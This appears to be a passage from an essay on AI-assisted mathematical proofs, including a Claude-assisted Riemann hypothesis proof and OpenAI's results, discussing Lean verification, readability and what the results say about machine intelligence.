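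On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had produced with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together, but not of what Claude would have done alone.

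### What has been checked

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone still has to make sure that the code proves the right statement. The next day, people who develop and use Lean certified both the steps and the statement in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had run the code, two tools had matched its conclusion to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

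Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in the October release had Lean versions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Experts have worked through the proof of the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how reliably the unreleased model produces such proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating any claim that one agent solved a problem in a single attempt as unverified until others can repeat it.

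A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the September Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this dispute and also reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, while a committee of physicists examines it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, but nobody outside their team had checked it in the first days after they posted it.

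### Can mathematicians follow the proofs?

A computer can check a proof that no person understands. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the October manuscripts unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most interesting ones. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that mathematicians were learning little from the September result.

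An idea can be understandable even if it is written up unclearly. Number theorists came to understand the proof of the weaker Riemann result, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it used hidden connections between ideas mathematicians already had and introduced no new concepts. Those ideas included techniques developed by two of the people who later studied the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, lists recurring patterns in the manuscripts, including established methods applied in new settings and rediscoveries of earlier work that the manuscripts did not cite.

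Others have already built on the release. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) strengthens the bound of 7/8, with help from an OpenAI model. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses another of the October results, but relies on its Lean code instead of its text. Mathematicians can therefore use a machine's theorem without first working through its written proof.

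The full Riemann proof is harder to follow. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought no human yet fully understood it. For now, mathematicians can check the theorem and use it without seeing why it is true, as in the example of the in-principle reading.

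But that example required that they could never see why, whereas the proof became easier to approach within days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 percent of its original length. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had by then written 265 pages of a still incomplete account of the mathematical ideas, with help from three AI systems.

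Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the core argument. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In the simplest case, a number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. Others have written expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, with a large contribution from AI, but no independent mathematician had fully reviewed them by the beginning of December.

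Two weeks is also a very short time to spend on a difficult proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to work through it, even though a person had written it for human readers. If nobody understands the Riemann proof after decades of effort, that will be much better evidence that people cannot understand it even in principle.

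### Memory, knowledge, speed or copies?

The mathematical results could come from something other than amplified capacity, such as the number of copies, which clearly matters in some cases. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. They needed about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If this is superintelligence, it is a good example of collective superintelligence.

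OpenAI says nearly every October result came from one agent and one prompt, which would mean that thousands of copies were not necessary. But OpenAI has described earlier Pro models as running several lines of reasoning in parallel, so "one agent" may still involve something like a small team. The company also tried about 4,000 problems, which is easier for a machine that can work on many at once than for a mathematician who may spend years on one.

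Knowledge is probably just as important. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature is well placed to find methods from one field that solve problems in another. People can do this too when they happen to read the right papers. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described similar changes that might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody had connected the two sets before Swanson, who had an ordinary human working memory but had read both.

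Speed and persistence may explain much of the Riemann proof. Alpöge said that his code "is full of garbage", and the later versions show that most of it was unnecessary. Code length is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it, but the first version looks more like the product of a very long search than of an immediate insight into why the hypothesis had to be true.

After allowing for all this, some of the improvement may still come from relating more things at once or from planning and checking better. Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment like the one in which DeepMind switched off AlphaGo Zero's search. They would keep a model's training fixed, vary how much of a problem it could use at once, and give every version the same total computation. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that OpenAI has not released.

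### What each position can claim

People who expect a new kind of mind can point out that machines have gone well past the best human in several demanding fields. *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?* (Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang, 2024) argued that models trained on human language would exceed people in the quantity of their knowledge but were very unlikely to reason orders of magnitude better. It compared such a model to a perfect model of birdsong, which would have difficulty explaining relativity. Models have since solved problems whose answers were nowhere in their training data, so they can go beyond what people have written. It is still unclear whether they reason orders of magnitude better than people, because the proofs that experts have analyzed are made from human ideas.

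The record comes closest to supporting the in-practice reading. Producing hundreds of results at about three hours each is far beyond any mathematician, and probably beyond any existing group in the same time. But the reading requires that people could not do the work in any feasible time. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, a person solved the most famous of these problems at about the same time as the machine.

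Grandmasters, Go professionals and number theorists have all learned something that a machine found first, and Deutsch and others can cite them as evidence that humans already have the only kind of general intelligence. There is no example so far of a machine finding an idea that people cannot understand. But mathematicians are using AI to shorten and explain the longest proof, and if that help becomes indispensable, people will again disagree about what counts as an aid. A student understands the proof if they follow each step, even if a machine has to keep simplifying it, but not if they simply rely on the machine to confirm that the proof is sound.

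The uneven performance of machines supports people who doubt that human differences are a good guide to minds beyond the human range. In people, a good working memory usually comes with good reasoning. But engineers have built machines that could hold a whole novel in memory yet made mistakes about which number came last, and a Go program that no champion could beat in a normal game yet failed to detect that a ring of its own stones was in danger. These results are not evidence against the possibility of minds far better than ours, but they suggest that testing machines would tell us more about what such a mind could do than comparing brilliant people with ordinary ones.
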